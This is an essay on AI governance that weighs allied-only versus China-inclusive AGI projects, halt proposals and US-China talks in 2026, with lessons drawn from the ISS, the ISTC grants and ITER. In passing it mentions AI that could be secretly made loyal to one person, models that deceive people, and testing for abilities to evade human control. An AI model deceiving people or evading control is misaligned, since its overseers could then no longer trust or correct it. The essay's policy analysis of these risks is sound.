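Democracies can also make major decisions undemocratically. The US government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and the vice president. In July 1945, Britain consented to using the bomb against Japan, as the consent clause required, but British and American voters had no say because they didn't know the bomb existed.

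Hadshar and Davidson worry that a single Western project would repeat this on a larger scale. With no competitors, fewer outside experts could detect abuses, such as someone secretly making the AI loyal to themselves. The project's leaders could promise to respect checks and balances, but it would be easier to break those promises than to escape the pressures of competition. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, although they are very uncertain.

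*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests protections for a project run by the US government. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block new training runs, and staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. These checks would be stronger than a promise from the project's leaders. But Congress, where foreign partners have no votes, could repeal them, just as it overrode the atomic partnership in 1946.

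### Would China fear an allied project less?

Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten China less than an American one. If China could not win the race, he thinks it would have to accept American dominance, make a deal, or use threats and coercion that could escalate. Coercion is more likely if China fears a surprise attack. With an American project, one president could secretly order an attack using advanced AI, but an allied project would require winning over several allies and companies, which would be hard to do without China finding out.

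Beijing would be reassured only if it believed the partners could stop an attack. Under Belfield's plan, the US government could order one from clusters on its own soil without asking anyone. The partners might notice and warn China or protest, but an AI-enabled cyberattack could be over before they did. A partner veto over military use would reassure Beijing more, especially if the partners could enforce it by shutting down the machines. Giving each partner its own copy of the model would reassure it less, because China would then have to worry about an attack by any of them.

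Beijing would also have to believe that the partners would want to stop an attack. Several of Belfield's candidates are American military allies, and one is Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Britain's secret consent in 1945 is a discouraging precedent, although Britain was already at war with Japan and was the only partner whose agreement the United States needed. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. If the members of an allied project had to make the same choice, China would have reason to see them as a bloc rather than as checks on the United States.

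Even independent partners would make the project more powerful. If Beijing thought their help doubled the damage a surprise attack could do, the partners would have to cut the chance of an attack by more than half to reduce the expected harm.

Members of a joint project would have to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. Belfield suggests passing some of this on to China, along with edited safety-test results. That could reassure Beijing about the training runs it knew of, provided its own inspectors could check the reports. The inspectors would also need a way to look for secret runs elsewhere.

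China may fear being dominated by the first country to build AGI more than it fears a surprise attack. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if AI improves quickly enough after AGI, the first project to build it could become a de facto world government. They expect excluded countries that foresee this to be more willing to steal model weights, neglect safety or launch military strikes. A promise not to attack would not remove that fear, because China could lose its independence without being attacked. They therefore want excluded countries to receive major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a project might be unable to use a decisive advantage without provoking retaliation, and that it should then prioritize diplomacy over winning.

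## The case for including China

Supporters of including China mainly want to remove the only serious outside competitor. They also hope that each side could watch the other from within, and that a project that included China could claim to act for more than one bloc. China might not believe any promise that an allied project made to it, but as a member it would have its own people inside the project and its own votes on what to train and deploy.

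*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), suggests that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Including China would therefore make a pause roughly four times as long, but other countries would have to join for it to last.

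The claim to act for more than one bloc is weaker, because the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people. China would bring some goodwill from poorer countries. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships in July 2026 with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South. But those nations would have no votes in a two-member project, and could see it as two powers dividing the technology between them.

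### MAGIC and its monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could launch MAGIC with a few supporters, if they promised early that every other country could join. Each member would order its cloud-computing companies to block training runs above the limit, and members would check each other's enforcement. Members would also stop selling AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules.

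MAGIC needs every capable state to sign because it would deliberately work slowly. Its researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. They would move on to slightly more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), a follow-up proposal, pairs MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computing power so that it could work this way without being drawn into a race. If China stayed outside, it could ignore the limit and would probably overtake MAGIC during the first long wait, unless export controls slowed it enough.

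Hausenloy and colleagues propose reducing the risk of espionage by having many countries join the ban but letting few people into the most advanced research. The project would choose researchers for their expertise, screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to represent many countries. Scientists would work in separate groups at a neutral site, perhaps in Singapore, and the project would vet its findings before sharing them, even with members.

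These precautions make it harder for members to monitor each other. China could give up its own frontier development for a laboratory it could barely monitor. Hausenloy and colleagues think states would still join for economic benefits and greater safety. MAGIC would begin by sharing scientific and medical discoveries, which costs almost nothing, and later distribute the profits from general-purpose AI. This offer is good for a country with no frontier developer but much worse for China, which has many.

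The paper does not address whether governments would accept such a plan. One of its precedents is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that did the same job. AI developers have no equivalent substitute, because safer systems carry a "safety tax", meaning the performance, time or money given up to make them safe.

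### Stopping together instead of building together

The MIRI draft would ban dangerous development without creating a shared laboratory. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until developers can build it safely. It would outlaw training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could make new decisions only unanimously. Either country could also veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections.

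Governments would track down existing AI chips, and inspectors would have access to the data centres that hold them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and, at full speed, would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A secret site with 1,600 of them, costing about $50 million, could do it in about a week. Inspectors would therefore have to find sites that are tiny by the standards of frontier AI.

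Controlling chips would not be enough, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. The draft also bans research that moves AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers to check what those people were working on.

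A halt that worked would end the race between the United States and China as completely as a joint project would. It would also protect American know-how better, although Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak some sensitive information. If the agreement collapsed, no country could leave with a jointly built AGI, and the United States would resume the race with far more chips than China.

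But nobody would get AGI during the halt, which could last decades. A halt is therefore a poor substitute for a joint project if the goal is to have AGI soon, but a good one if the main goal is to avoid a reckless race. It could also be a step towards a joint project. Scher and colleagues say the conditions for lifting the limits might include a globally monitored development project and years of success in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

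The draft also becomes less effective the longer governments wait. Once a trained model can do a large share of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as limit new training. Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to require more intrusive inspections.

### Would China agree?

Chinese officials have often called for international rules on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In 2023, China's foreign ministry supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries must keep improving their measures to prevent a loss of control over AI.

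Some prominent Chinese scientists have warned bluntly about the dangers of AI. Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

MIRI advocates a halt and chose statements that make a halt look achievable. None of the officials it quotes offered to stop frontier training or share a laboratory. A country that is behind also has a selfish reason to call for limits, because they would slow the leader. That makes the statements weaker evidence of concern about safety, but it doesn't make China less likely to sign. The United States would give up more than China, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks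 of their plan. The officials also prefer to work through the United Nations, which fits MAGIC's open membership better than a two-country council.

Some supporters of cooperation argue that China is not racing to AGI and mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy. Its AI regulations are some evidence for this. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes them as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. Chinese companies have also placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

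There is also evidence that China is racing. Bessent said the orders were missing because China was trying to build up its own chip industry, which would make it a stronger competitor later. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, writes that the two countries are in an accelerating race and that China's regulations did not slow innovation dramatically. In a memo before the leaders met in May 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, saw Xi's appearance in Shanghai as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Chinese companies are clearly competing near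 the frontier, but it is less clear that their government has made AGI a goal.

If China were not racing, the case for a shared laboratory would be weaker. Admitting China would not remove a serious competitor, and it would teach Chinese engineers things their government had not been trying to learn. A halt would look more attractive, since China would lose little by agreeing to one. An allies-only project would look worse, because it could start the race its founders feared.

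### The talks of 2026

In public, the United States has been more reluctant than China. Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine of stability. The leaders discussed AI safeguards but signed nothing on the subject, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). After the summit, the governments agreed to set up an official AI dialogue.

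The United States and China announced the details in September, when Xi visited Washington. The dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and the governments would also have a new channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the talks. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In mid-November, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*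 (2026).

Xi sounded more open to working together than Trump. Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reported that he urged the two countries to use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. His specific suggestions, to keep talking and to work together against misuse, were more modest. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

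The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish guardrails, but did not say what these would be. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. Trump said at the same gathering that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work.

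None of this is close to joint development, which would need a common budget, shared chips, voting rules and limits on training elsewhere. The two governments have announced no agreement on any of these. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their halt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence building, and an incident channel would belong in that first stage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

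### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest. The countries would tell each other about new threats and share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. American researchers have more experience with frontier safety research, and Chinese officials have more experience regulating AI.

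Some methods of testing for an ability also help developers build it. Sheehan would therefore share only methods that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. This rule does not cover the danger that Stafford and colleagues found in their race model, where making a technology safer can lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have held back.

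The talks would also help each government judge how careful the other is being. Sheehan expects both to assume the worst if they lack information. An American official could not believe that China took a risk seriously just because a Chinese counterpart said so, but detailed questions would often show whether the Chinese side had thought about it. Sheehan would not offer China access to American chips in exchange for safety measures, because he doubts that governments will do safety work well as a reluctant concession.

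This plan is much closer to what the two governments have agreed to than MAGIC or a halt is. An allied project could also adopt it without admitting China, which weakens the argument that cooperating with China on safety requires making it a member. But the plan would leave both countries free to race, and Sheehan admits that it might not be enough.

### Secret second projects

Sheehan's plan can work without trust because neither country has to stop developing AI. An inclusive project or a halt would require both to stop their own frontier training, and each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips.

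MAGIC's safeguards against secret state projects are weak. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs, but a government with its own secret data centre would not need to rent from them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest adding a registry of chips. The MIRI draft goes further by requiring inspectors to find the chips and monitor their use, but Scher and colleagues still list secret state projects among the main ways their agreement could fail.

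A shared laboratory could make a secret project easier, because staff could take its methods home, but it could also make such a project less dangerous by staying ahead of it. Suppose a secret project had the same methods as the joint project but only one-hundredth of its computing power. If better methods continued to cut the computation needed by two-thirds a year, the secret project would need about four years to match what the joint project could train today. If all legal projects halted, a secret one would only have to pass existing models. MAGIC would have the same weakness whenever its researchers stopped to wait for a breakthrough.

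Suspicion could break up an agreement even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues write that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence would have a strong reason to abandon the agreement first.

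## The space station: Russia brought in, China left out

No rival powers have run a joint AGI project, but the International Space Station (ISS) is a useful precedent because its members brought in one rival, Russia, and left out another, China. In 1993 they invited Russia, whose Soviet predecessor had raced the United States to the Moon, to help build the station. In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA, the American space agency, from most direct cooperation with China, which has since built its own station.

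### Russia's price of entry

Space cooperation between Washington and Moscow had always depended on politics. As Logsdon and Millar recount in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (2001), an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975, and in 1977 the two countries agreed to study a joint station. The Carter administration dropped the plan in response to Soviet human rights violations and the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration let the wider agreement on space lapse in 1982. Plans for a shared station revived only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

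By 1993 the Russian and American space station programmes were both in trouble. Russia hoped to replace its station, Mir, but state orders had fallen steeply and its space companies were searching desperately for foreign customers. The United States was planning a station called Freedom with Japan, Canada and nine European countries. In June the project survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215. A year later, with Russia as a partner, the redesigned station won its House vote by a margin of more than 100.

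The Clinton administration also invited Russia for foreign-policy reasons. It wanted to support President Boris Yeltsin, keep rocket engineers from working for hostile states, and give Russian companies a reason to obey limits on missile exports. Leon Fuerth, Vice President Al Gore's national security adviser and a main designer of the invitation, described a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble".

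A Russian contract with India was an obstacle to bringing Russia into the space station. The Russian trading company Glavkosmos had agreed to sell the Indian Space Research Organisation cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold fuel, and the technology to make more. The United States considered this a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict exports of missile technology. Russia was not a member, and it argued that such specialised engines would be hard to convert for weapons. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year bans on imports from both organisations and on government contracts with them, according to a briefing archived by the Federation of American Scientists.

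Clinton used the station to break the deadlock. Yeltsin reportedly suggested that Russia might cancel the contract if the United States made up for the lost revenue. The Americans answered that a part in the station and access to the market for launching commercial satellites were incentive enough. They also threatened sanctions against more Russian organisations, but delayed them until 15 July 1993 so that the two presidents could talk. On that day Russia agreed to follow the MTCR and to keep the engine technology from India. The next day NASA signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role in the station. Scherr reported in *US, Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines* (1993) that Russia would apply the rules from 1 November and that American officials denied compensating Russia for the lost sale.

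Russia still gained from the bargain. In September the United States agreed to pay it $400 million for services in the early stages of the joint programme, under contracts running through 1997. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that the Indian deal was worth an estimated $350 million, and that opponents accused Russia's leaders of trading the country's interests for American political support. Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). The station's members invited Russia to join on 6 December, and it accepted ten days later.

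India lost access to the technology, but it bought seven of the engines under a new contract and sped up work on an engine of its own. FlightGlobal reported that India had set aside almost half of its $330 million space budget for 1995–96 for the rocket that would carry the engine. The trade that brought Russia into the space station therefore gave India a stronger reason to build its own technology.

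### What the United States got for its money

Supporters claimed that Russian participation would save $2 billion. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, found no net savings. From the $2 billion, GAO's *Space Station* (1994) subtracted at least $1.4 billion for changes to accommodate Russia and another $400 million because Russian hardware would contribute less than NASA had expected.

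NASA had expected Russia's help to bring completion forward by 15 months and save $1.6 billion, but the delays that followed wiped out most or all of that saving. Russia had promised to supply the Service Module, which would house the crew and help control the station while the partners assembled it. NASA began to worry about Russian funding in late 1995. The Russian government repeatedly promised to solve the problem, then admitted in autumn 1996 that lack of money would delay the module. GAO's *Space Station* (1997) put the delay at eight months. NASA budgeted an extra $300 million from its other programmes, partly to build a temporary replacement for the module's engines. A later GAO audit noted that by 1999 NASA's plans included paying the Russian Space Agency to finish hardware that Russia had promised as its own contribution.

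Not all the station's problems came from Russia. By July 1997 Boeing, the main American contractor, was $355 million over budget.

The effect on missile exports is harder to measure. In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar held a workshop with specialists on Russia and security, under a NASA contract that left the two editors independent. Most of the specialists thought the station had made Russian space companies more careful. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export-control commission, which rejected a proposed contract with Taiwan. Hardly any of Russia's known major station contractors had been publicly accused of serious violations. But Western partners may have picked the companies with the best products and the least need for risky sales, which could explain part of their good record. One participant thought the effect was hardly significant, because the programme reached only a small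 part of the rocket industry and basic missile technology was already 50 years old and widely available.

The specialists saw much less influence on Russian policy as a whole. One said the space programme would not make the Russian government give up its relationship with Iran, because the relationship was too lucrative.

Another participant pointed out that China's crew capsule, Shenzhou, was clearly an upgraded version of Russia's Soyuz. The United States had brought Russia into the space station project, but Russian technology was still reaching China. An allied AGI project would have the same weakness if any member kept close commercial ties with Chinese developers.

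### Paying weapons scientists

The United States also paid former Soviet scientists directly. In 1992 it joined the European Union, Japan and Russia in founding the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research. The centre began work in March 1994, and a similar one in Ukraine started funding projects a year later.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how the grants worked. Scientists sent proposals through their institutes to their own governments, which had to approve them. American officials then checked the proposals for military uses. They rejected one for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also recommended against projects in which fewer than half of the scientists were senior weapons scientists. The centres paid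 the money straight into the scientists' bank accounts. A senior scientist typically earned $20 to $22 a day, when the average daily wage in Russia was about $4.

By the end of 2000 the United States had funded 590 projects, which employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists. Estimates of the number of such scientists at the Soviet collapse range from 30,000 to 75,000, so the American grants reached between 13 and 32 percent of them. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* list more than 76,000 people, including junior staff, and $569.4 million in research grants from all donors by the end of 2017, or about $7,500 per person.

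The grants paid for only part of the scientists' time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists spent four and a half months or less on American projects, and auditors had no right to find out what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal. As the US National Academies noted, GAO had warned in 1995 that most recipients still worked for institutes doing weapons work and might be spending some of their time on it.

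A similar programme at the US Department of Energy, meant to draw people away from weapons work, had more embarrassing problems. Auditors looked at a sample of 6,450 scientists it had paid and found that more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, according to Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental organisation. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told the auditors that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, FEDweek reported, so the money was helping those institutes stay open.

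The best evidence that grants changed scientists' intentions comes from Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. Deborah Yarsike Ball, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004, lists the main results. Overall, 21 percent of the scientists would consider moving to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Among those with Western grants the figure was 12 percent, and among the others it was 25 percent. (With half the sample in each group, these two rates average 18.5 percent, so the 21 percent presumably rests on a slightly different count.)

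Ball concluded that the programmes worked. The gap is large, but some of it may have existed before anyone received a grant. Reviewers chose the projects, and the scientists they chose may have been more able or already more comfortable working with the West. Comparing recipients with unsuccessful applicants would be fairer, but the sample had only about 70 of them, and the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied. The survey also missed the institutes of the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which refused access, and it measured what scientists would consider, not what they did. The money for the survey came from the State Department's programme for the centre, whose effects the survey was testing.

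Russia eventually left the International Science and Technology Center. The founding agreement had taken effect only provisionally, pending ratification by the Russian parliament, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Nearly 20 years after the founding, WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reported that Russia had been signalling for more than a year that it would withdraw. It linked the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. The centre moved from Moscow to Astana, Kazakhstan, in July 2015, and its 2018 list of members did not include Russia.

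### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

China received no comparable offer. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, put a clause into the spending law of April 2011 that cut off most of NASA's direct dealings with China. Wolf had long criticised China's policies in Tibet and its treatment of religious minorities and dissidents. He said the United States did not want to give China a chance to exploit American technology and had "nothing to gain" from dealing with it, according to Physics Today's *US spending bill prohibits some US-China collaborations* (2011). China's crewed space programme also answers to a department of its Central Military Commission, whereas Russia had created a civilian space agency in 1992, which gave NASA a partner outside the armed forces.

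The Wolf Amendment restricts US work with China in space but doesn't ban all of it. As quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, it stops NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also may not pay to host official Chinese visitors. The two agencies can work with China if they clear a project with Congress beforehand, but in practice cooperation has stalled.

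The restriction applies to Chinese institutions more than to Chinese people. NASA grants can support a Chinese student or visiting researcher who has no current affiliation with a Chinese university, according to *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China*, guidance from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. NASA's contractors can also buy ordinary commercial products from Chinese companies, according to Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*. Some joint research survived too. NASA suspended work with China on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape, rotation and gravity, but in November 2013 Kulacki reported in *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* that the work was resuming.

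The clause covers only bilateral work, so it doesn't expressly prevent the station's members from admitting China together. But Russia's entry began bilaterally. NASA and the Russian Space Agency worked out the technical plan, and the United States then asked Japan, Canada and the Europeans to approve it. NASA could not repeat those steps with China without first clearing them with Congress.

The clause could also affect an AGI project that includes China, since it names the White House science office as well as NASA. While it remains in force, that office would need clearance to plan the project with China, though departments the clause doesn't mention would not.

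### Did exclusion create Tiangong?

China had already planned a space station before the United States left it out of the ISS. A common account, which the website New Space Economy repeats, is correct that China launched its own space laboratories after the exclusion.

The Chinese leadership approved the crewed space programme on 21 September 1992, nearly 15 months before the invitation to Russia and almost 19 years before the Wolf Amendment. It planned a crewed flight, then a temporary station, then a permanent one. American allies had been partners in Space Station Freedom since 1988, but China and the Soviet Union were both outside that group. China therefore approved its programme before it had seen a rival join a project that rejected China.

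The programme's timetable offers a rough way to check whether its pace changed after 2011. The table compares the usually cited target dates with what happened, with each delay measured from the end of the target year.

| Stage | Target | Achieved | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crewed flight | 2002 | October 2003 | 9 months |
| Temporary station | 2010 | September 2011 | 9 months |
| Permanent station | 2020 | First module in April 2021, third in October 2022 | 4 to 22 months |

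If the amendment had sped up the programme, the permanent station should have arrived early, or at least with a shorter delay than the other stages. Its first module was delayed slightly less than those stages, but its last was delayed more. The temporary station, Tiangong-1, launched only five months after the amendment, so China must have built most of it beforehand. Exclusion may still have affected the programme's speed. China was already outside the partnership before the amendment made its exclusion more formal, so nobody can observe how fast it would have moved as a member.

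Before Russia joined the ISS, it planned to replace Mir with a station called Mir-2, and it proposed that the United States use Mir-2 as the core of a joint station. After Russia was admitted, what might have been a competing station became part of the ISS. If China had been admitted, it might likewise have spent its money on an ISS module instead of its own station. But Russia struggled to pay even for the Service Module, and without the ISS it might have had no new station. China had enough money to build its own station, and might have done so while also taking part in the ISS.

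Exclusion more clearly increased China's independence. China built all three modules of Tiangong, where crews, usually of three, have lived continuously since June 2022. It launches its own crews and supplies, and needs no other country's agreement to run the station. As a member of the ISS, China would have had to share decisions about running the station, and a quarrel with Washington could have put its access at risk.

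China can also choose its own partners. In February 2025 it signed an agreement with Pakistan to fly a Pakistani astronaut, and two candidates went to China for training in April 2026. One of them, Muhammad Zeeshan Ali, took off for Tiangong on 25 November with two Chinese crewmates for a stay of about a week, as Smith reported in *First Pakistani Astronaut Enroute to Tiangong* (2026). Ali was the first foreigner to fly on a Chinese spacecraft. The flight brought China prestige, but one short visit, more than four years after crews began living there continuously, isn't a rival international partnership. China's position may improve if the ISS closes. The Jerusalem Post's *Beijing's space flight launches with three-man crew* noted that China is promoting Tiangong as a centre for cooperation while the American-led station may be retired by 2030.

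Tiangong is therefore weak evidence that excluding China from an AGI project would speed up Chinese development. It is better evidence that exclusion will not stop a country that already has a plan, money and engineers, all of which China's AI industry has.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The United States could win Russia's cooperation cheaply because Russia was poor. The United States paid $400 million, slightly more than India had offered for the engines. China's AI companies are much better off. By Belfield's estimate, a payment of that size would cover well under 1 percent of the cost of a leading data centre in 2030. The United States would have to offer China something it could not easily buy or build, such as advanced chips or a real share of control.

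Grants for individual researchers would also have less effect in China than they had in Russia. In Physics Today's *US research grants are critical to former Soviet weapons scientists*, the physicist Frank von Hippel said it was fair to call the science centres a welfare programme, though a critically important one. He put a Russian scientist's typical salary at $200 a month, so a grant paying $20 a day could double a month's income in ten days. Employers compete for Chinese AI researchers, and an outside project would have to outbid those employers.

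The centres also show how hard it is to know what researchers are doing. The MIRI draft relies on governments keeping track of the people who could advance AI. American auditors could not do this even for scientists the United States was paying, because the agreements covered only the hours spent on the projects it funded. An inclusive AGI project would need much stronger monitoring rights than the ISTC had, including in military laboratories, which Russia kept closed.

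The United States made Russia's entry depend on a specific change in behaviour that it could check. It knew about the Indian contract and could find out whether Russia had delivered the technology. The members of a joint AGI project could set a similar condition for China, such as that Chinese companies stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. They could not use this method to check the most important promise, to stop secret frontier training, because there would be no contract or customer to watch.

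The comparison is also limited because the United States invited Russia after the Cold War had ended, when Yeltsin wanted closer ties with the West and both governments were looking for a project to symbolise them. In the race models' terms, enmity had already fallen, and the station was more a result of that than its cause. China and the United States are still competing, so the Apollo–Soyuz docking of 1975 may be a closer parallel. The plans that followed it collapsed within a few years.

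Once it existed, the ISS partnership proved much harder to break. Russia was still part of it more than four years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and SpacePolicyOnline listed a Russian cargo ship due at the station on 26 November 2026. One reason may be that the partners needed each other's equipment, while the science centre mostly sent money in one direction and Russia could later do without it. An AGI project might last longer if China supplied something the other members could not easily replace. They would then face the problem NASA had with the Service Module, except that China might withhold its contribution by choice.

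The partners could also stay together through years of hostility because a space station gives its members little military advantage. The main military risk came from the companies that built it, some of which also made missile parts. A partner that left would lose the use of a laboratory, and the modules would stay in orbit. AGI could decide a war or make its owner dominant without one, and a departing member might be able to take a copy. Governments that distrusted each other would have to consider, after every quarrel, whether the others were about to take the finished system for themselves.

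## What rival members learn from taking part

A government that left a joint AGI project without stealing anything would still take knowledge home. The project could withhold model weights, training data and most computer code, because nobody can memorise them and a member would have them only if the project gave it a copy.

Training methods are much harder to contain. A method can take years of experiments to discover, yet an engineer may be able to explain it in a few sentences. Experimental results are also easy to remember in outline. Developers seldom publish their failed experiments, but knowing about them can be as useful as knowing what worked, because a follower can avoid repeating them. People learn engineering skills, such as keeping thousands of chips working together or noticing early that a training run is going wrong, by doing the work. Engineers who went home would take all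 of this knowledge with them. Even if they had signed confidentiality agreements, a foreign court could do little about someone working for the Chinese government.

China is a full member of ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It also paid to join Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, but the Europeans kept it out of the sensitive parts.

### What ITER's rules give each member

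China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. Europe contributes 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the others 9.1 percent each, according to the ITER Organization, which runs the project. Members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings instead of money. A 2024 breakdown from the ITER Organization (2025) lists 14 work packages for China, including all the magnet supports, 65.2 percent of the conductor for one set of magnets and 7.5 percent of the conductor for another.

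This arrangement spreads manufacturing skill among the members, which is what they want. The American law that authorised joining ITER required the United States to make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology components, as the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) explains. The law also required full American access to the reactor's data.

Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), a member owns what it invents while working on ITER, but must give every other member a free and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer the other members terms at least as good as it offers anyone else. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a shared database in which members' agencies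 and contractors declare their inventions so that others can ask for licences. US ITER (2025), which manages the American contribution, advertises this arrangement as a bargain because the United States pays 9.09 percent of construction costs and 13 percent of operating costs and receives all of the science. China pays the same share of construction costs and has the same rights.

ITER members have more protection for what they knew beforehand. If the project needs a member's earlier inventions, the member must license them for public research, but it does not have to license its trade secrets. The ITER Organization can use those secrets to build and run the reactor. The member only has to try to sell other members a licence or the finished part.

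Know-how counts as intellectual property under these rules only if someone has documented it, so the rules don't cover what an engineer remembers. ITER appoints staff for up to five years, distributes posts partly according to members' contributions, and accepts visiting researchers and employees on loan from members. Members can therefore expect trained people to return home regularly.

Under the ITER fusion agreement, any member except Europe, the host, can give notice of withdrawal after ten years, and it keeps its licences after it leaves. In an AGI project, the same terms would let China leave with a legal right to keep using everything the members had invented together.

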